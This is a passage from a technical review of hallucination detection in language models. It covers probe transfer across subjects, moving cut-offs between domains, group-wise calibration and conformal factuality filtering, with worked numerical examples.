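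*Rift* (2026) reports that a linear probe on Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on lies about one subject (geography, science or history), perfectly separated lies from honest answers in the other two. The AUROC was 1.000 in all six combinations of training and test subject. These scores call for caution because, as the paper acknowledges, the probe may have picked up the surface structure of the lies, which could be the same in every subject.

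Subject and task aren't always easy to tell apart. BioASQ's biology questions ask for facts, as general questions do, but probes trained on either kind didn't transfer well to the other. In Poulis and colleagues' tests, a probe trained on one-step sums had an average AUROC of 0.96 on statements about cities, although arithmetic and geography seem to have little in common. The sums and the city statements were both short and had the same layout, so a shared format may help more than a shared subject.

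These experiments also differ in what the probe scores:

| Source | What the probe scores | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| Orgad and colleagues | One answer in a response of any length | A wrong answer |
| Azizian and colleagues | One answer per question | A wrong answer |
| Simhi and colleagues | Short answers | A wrong answer |
| *Rift* | Answers to questions | A lie |
| Poulis and colleagues | Single statements | A false statement |
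| Ying and colleagues | Mostly single statements, and some model replies | A false statement or a lie |
| Dubanowska and colleagues | Whole responses | Content that the supplied text doesn't support |
| Rathmayr and colleagues | Whole responses | Content that the supplied text doesn't support |

None of them scores the separate claims in a long text, so we can only infer how well a claim-level probe would handle a new task. Claims should be less vulnerable in one respect. All the claims in a summary share the same prompt and task, so a cue such as JSON can't help or hurt when the probe compares two of them. A claim-level probe would also score an unsupported claim on its own, whereas the grounding probe uses an average over the whole summary, and one claim in 20 makes up only about a twentieth of that average.

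Claims could be harder than short answers in another respect. A short answer has one obvious place to apply the probe, but a claim in a summary may draw on words from several sentences of the source, and its error may lie in how the summary combines them. Training a probe on single claims from biographies and testing it on single claims from summaries by the same model would settle much of this. The test would also need to score the same claims with consistency, likelihood and stated confidence to check whether the ranking changes.

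## Thresholds and calibration across groups and subject areas

Interpreting a signal's scores, such as deciding what a score of 0.6 means, requires labelled claims. These labels can be used to set a cut-off between claims to accept and claims to flag, to fit a calibration curve that converts each score into a probability that the claim is true, or to support an error guarantee, for instance that at least 90% of filtered biographies will contain no false claim. Because labels are expensive, there is an incentive to do this work once, on biographies of fairly famous people, and use the results everywhere.

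A cut-off or calibration curve fitted on one group can fail on another even if the signal separates true from false claims equally well in both. In the earlier detector example, raising the share of false claims from 10% to 50% lowered the chance that an accepted claim is true from 96% to 73% at the same cut-off. A calibration curve fitted at the 10% share would also overstate the chance that a claim is true at the 50% share.

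If only the share of true claims has changed, from $p_{\text{old}}$ to $p_{\text{new}}$, a simple correction repairs the curve:

$$\text{odds}_{\text{new}} = \text{odds}_{\text{old}} \times \frac{p_{\text{new}}/(1-p_{\text{new}})}{p_{\text{old}}/(1-p_{\text{old}})}$$

In the example, accepted claims had 24:1 odds of being true, and the odds for claims in general fell from 9:1 to 1:1. Dividing the accepted claims' odds by the same factor of 9 gives about 2.67:1, or a 73% probability of being true. This correction requires an estimate of the new share of true claims, which takes far fewer labels than fitting a new calibration curve. But it isn't enough if false claims have also become harder to spot.

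### Moving a cut-off from biographies to science

Bouchard and colleagues tuned cut-offs on Llama 4 Maverick's biographies and tested them on its science and geography answers, and vice versa. They used half of each dataset for tuning and half for testing, and chose the cut-off with the highest F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$. Their reported values are consistent with counting true claims as positives. In that case, precision is the share of accepted claims that are true, and recall is the share of true claims that are accepted.

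| Signal | Biographies, own cut-off | Biographies, cut-off from science | Science, own cut-off | Science, cut-off from biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency (entailment) | 0.840 | 0.812 | 0.844 | 0.829 |
| Graph-based consistency | 0.847 | 0.827 | 0.843 | 0.833 |
| Question-based consistency | 0.814 | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.844 |
| Accepting every claim | 0.814 | | 0.847 | |

A borrowed cut-off costs at most 0.028, and the researchers conclude that cut-offs can move between domains with minimal loss. Yet the AUROC of the same entailment scores fell from 0.79 on biographies to 0.67 on science. The last row of the table, which is not from their paper, explains how both can be true. Accepting every claim gives a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of true claims $p$, so

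$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

Llama's accuracy was 0.686 on biographies and 0.734 on science, which gives 0.814 and 0.847.

On biographies, the entailment signal's own cut-off beats accepting everything by 0.026, and the borrowed cut-off loses all of that gain. On science, no signal's own cut-off beats accepting everything. The question-based signal loses nothing with a borrowed cut-off because its own cut-off gave no gain. The pattern is similar for whole sentences in biographies, where the entailment score reached 0.625 with its own cut-off and 0.576 with the borrowed one, while accepting every sentence would give about 0.58.

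Lenient cut-offs tend to give a higher F1 when most claims are true. F1 equals twice the number of true claims accepted, divided by the number of claims accepted plus the number of true claims. Accepting one more claim therefore raises F1, on average, whenever its chance of being true is more than half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.84, this includes claims with only a 43% chance of being true.

A useful filter can therefore have a lower F1 than no filter. If 73% of claims are true, the detector from the earlier example reduces the share of accepted claims that are false from 27% to 12%, but its F1 is 0.837, versus 0.844 for accepting everything. The borrowed cut-offs may likewise have removed many false science claims. Checking this would require knowing, for each subject, the share of accepted claims that are false and the share of true claims lost.

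A cut-off chosen for one signal should not be used for another. On biographies, applying the graph-based cut-off to the entailment scores reduced F1 from 0.840 to 0.757, well below the F1 from accepting every claim.

### Calibration within groups

A calibration curve can be right on average but wrong for individual groups if the groups' errors cancel out. Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, looked for such calibration errors using biographies of 8,541 people written by Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. They grouped the people by number of Wikidata properties, nationality, sex, whether they played professional sport, and whether they had an entry in the film database IMDb. Using these attributes singly and in pairs gave 77 overlapping groups, such as women with fewer than 25 Wikidata properties. Each group had to include at least 5% of the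 test set.

They tested consistency with four extra samples, P(True) and a stated confidence from 1 to 5, weighted by the probability of each number. The error measure is a relative of ECE that squares the gap in each bin:

$$\text{ASCE} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{|B_k|}{N}\,\bigl(\text{share true}(B_k) - \text{mean confidence}(B_k)\bigr)^2$$

Its square root is a typical gap between confidence and truth. For Llama's raw consistency scores, that gap was 0.57.

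One way to recalibrate is Platt scaling, a logistic regression that converts the score $f$ into a probability. Liu and Wu compared it with a version that adds a term for each group attribute:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \lambda_0 + \lambda_1 f + \sum_g \lambda_g\, g$$

Here $g$ is 1 for people with the attribute and 0 for everyone else. If claims about people with few Wikidata properties are true less often than their scores would predict, the regression gives that attribute a negative weight and lowers the estimated probability that each such claim is true.

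The table gives the typical gap for Llama, calculated from the reported ASCE values.

| Signal | Ordinary scaling, everyone | Ordinary scaling, worst group | With group terms, everyone | With group terms, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| P(True) | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Stated confidence | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

With ordinary scaling, calibration was almost perfect overall, but confidence for one group was off by about 25 percentage points. The problem was nearly the same for all three signals, and the group terms removed about two-thirds of the gap for each.

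For consistency, the worst group for both models was people from Europe or the Middle East with few Wikidata properties. The five groups that gained most from the group terms all had few properties. Liu and Wu suggest that such people probably appear less often in the training data. But obscurity can't be the whole explanation, because professional athletes with equally few properties had a gap of only about 0.05 under ordinary scaling.

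A second method, histogram binning, replaces each score with the proportion of claims at that score that are true in the calibration data. The group version repeatedly corrects whichever combination of score and group has the largest error, weighted by size, until the results stop improving. This version reduced the worst-group gap for Llama's consistency scores from 0.28 to 0.12.

Both methods can only calibrate a signal to the labels they receive. Liu and Wu's labels came from an automatic checker built around Llama 2 7B. If the checker marked true facts about obscure people as unsupported, the group terms would reproduce that error.

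### Conformal filtering

Calibration concerns one claim at a time, but a reader may want a whole text without errors. Conformal filtering removes low-scoring claims until this is likely enough. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, introduced the approach for language models. It sets the cut-off as follows:

1. Take $n$ texts whose claims have both scores and truth labels.
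2. For each text, find the lowest cut-off that would remove every false claim. This is the score of its highest-scoring false claim.
3. Sort these $n$ cut-offs from low to high and take the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the error rate the user will tolerate.
4. In each new text, keep only the claims that score above it.

In the invented biography of Ilse Varnholt, the highest-scoring false claim is the one about orchids, at 0.6, so her biography needs a cut-off of 0.6. With 99 labelled biographies and $\alpha = 0.1$, the method uses the 90th smallest of their cut-offs. If that is 0.85, her filtered biography keeps only "botanist" and "German", losing two true claims along with the false ones.

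The guarantee relies on exchangeability, which means that the new text could equally well have been any of the labelled ones. The cut-off the new text needs is then equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among the 99 labelled texts' cut-offs, so the 90th value is high enough with a probability of at least 90%. This holds for any signal, however poor.

But this 90% is an average over all texts. Suppose 1,000 filtered biographies include 800 of well-known people and 200 of little-known people:

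| Group | Biographies | Still contain a false claim, one cut-off | Still contain a false claim, separate cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 800 | 40 (5%) | 80 (10%) |
| Tail | 200 | 60 (30%) | 20 (10%) |
| All | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 100 (10%) |

A single cut-off meets the target overall, but 30% of the tail biographies still contain an error. If requests were later split equally between head and tail people, the overall error rate would rise to 17.5%. Separate cut-offs meet the target in both groups by deleting more tail claims and fewer head claims.

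Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, found that with a single cut-off, the error rate in biographies by GPT-3.5-Turbo varied with the subject's Wikipedia page views. They sampled 8,516 names from Wikipedia and grouped them by monthly page views, from under 100 to over a million. Because the consistency scores were only weakly related to truth, the target allowed up to three false claims per biography. Their method fits a cut-off that depends on features of the prompt, such as the popularity group. It met the target in every group by keeping more claims about popular people and fewer about obscure ones.

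An exact guarantee for every individual prompt is impossible without strong assumptions about the data, so someone has to choose the groups in advance. Each group also needs its own labelled texts. If each group gets a separate cut-off, a 90% guarantee requires at least nine labelled biographies per group and a 99% guarantee at least 99, though a stable cut-off requires many more. With fewer than these minimums, the position in step 3 is higher than $n$.

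This limit affected Liu and Wu's results. On their large dataset, the group versions of two conformal methods brought error rates within groups closer to the target, though the gains were smaller than those from group-wise calibration. On a second set of 683 people, the group versions did no better than the ordinary ones. That set had over 17,000 claims per model, enough for group-wise calibration to help, but only 546 biographies for setting the conformal cut-offs.

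Their results for rare people also depended on the method. One method predicts the cut-off from all the scores in a biography. With it, the error rate among people with few Wikidata properties missed a 10% target by 5.6 percentage points for Llama and 6.6 for Mistral. Adding group features reduced these misses to 1.7 and 1.2 points. With a single cut-off for everyone, the largest misses followed no consistent pattern, and most of those reported were between 2 and 4 points. The smallest groups had only about 85 test biographies, so chance alone would produce misses of about 3 points.

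### When the calibration texts do not match

Separate cut-offs help when the mix of known groups changes, but not when the claims within a group change. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested conformal filters on biographies, mathematics problems and search questions. Unlike the four signals, the filters used a reference text to score claims. When the calibration claims came from GPT-4 and the test claims from a smaller open model, the share of error-free outputs could fall below the target, especially when the target was strict. The shortfall was largest in mathematics.

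In another test, they replaced a quarter of the true claims with plausible false ones. The share of error-free outputs again fell below the target. When they put the same proportion of false claims in the calibration set, the filter met the target again, but many more outputs were empty. An empty output counts as error-free, so a filter can meet its target by removing every claim.

A model may need a new cut-off when its inference settings change, even if the task stays the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) reports that, in tests of eight small models on four datasets, changing the sampling temperature or the numerical precision of the weights could undermine the conformal guarantee.

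### What recalibration leaves unchanged

In the earlier table of Varnholt's claims, the false claim about orchids has a consistency of 0.6 and the true one about Vienna has 0.5. Platt scaling with group terms lowers both scores if she belongs to a group with many false claims, but it can't rank the true claim above the false one, because all claims in the same biography get the same group terms. Histogram binning can reverse the order of two score levels if claims at the lower level are true more often in the calibration data, but it can't separate two claims with the same score.

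Recalibrating each group separately may still raise the pooled AUROC, because the scores then reflect which people the model describes inaccurately, as the popularity score did in the earlier example.

Liu and Wu also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between a claim's probability and its label (1 for true, 0 for false). Giving every claim a probability of 0.5 scores exactly 0.25. With group terms, Llama's highest Brier score in any group was 0.250 for P(True) and 0.248 for stated confidence. The probabilities in those groups were fairly well calibrated but hardly more useful for finding errors than giving every claim 0.5.

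Conformal filtering hides the same weakness by deleting claims. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) proves a group-wise guarantee that holds for any score, and notes that the guarantee doesn't determine how many claims remain. Suppose half the claims about little-known people are false and the scores are random. Any output with at least one claim then contains an error at least half the time, so guaranteeing that 90% of outputs are error-free means leaving at least 80% of them empty. Stated confidence was close to random in Ravikumar's recommendation test, where filtering on it barely changed the rate of invented titles.

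One alternative is to lower the guarantee instead of deleting text. Cherian and colleagues also let the guaranteed probability vary by prompt, aiming to keep at least 70% of the claims. A 90% guarantee removed nearly all of one GPT-3.5-Turbo answer about the shingles vaccine, while a 63% guarantee kept almost all of it. Across their medical questions, the guaranteed probabilities ranged from about 50% to 85%.

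Keeping more claims under the same guarantee requires a signal that ranks them better. The same researchers learned a weighted combination of consistency, two forms of self-assessment and a token probability similar to P(True). With a 90% guarantee on the medical answers, the combination kept 39% of the claims on average, compared with 24% for consistency alone. They set the weights using 1,421 labelled questions from the same medical collection, so a new subject might well need new weights.
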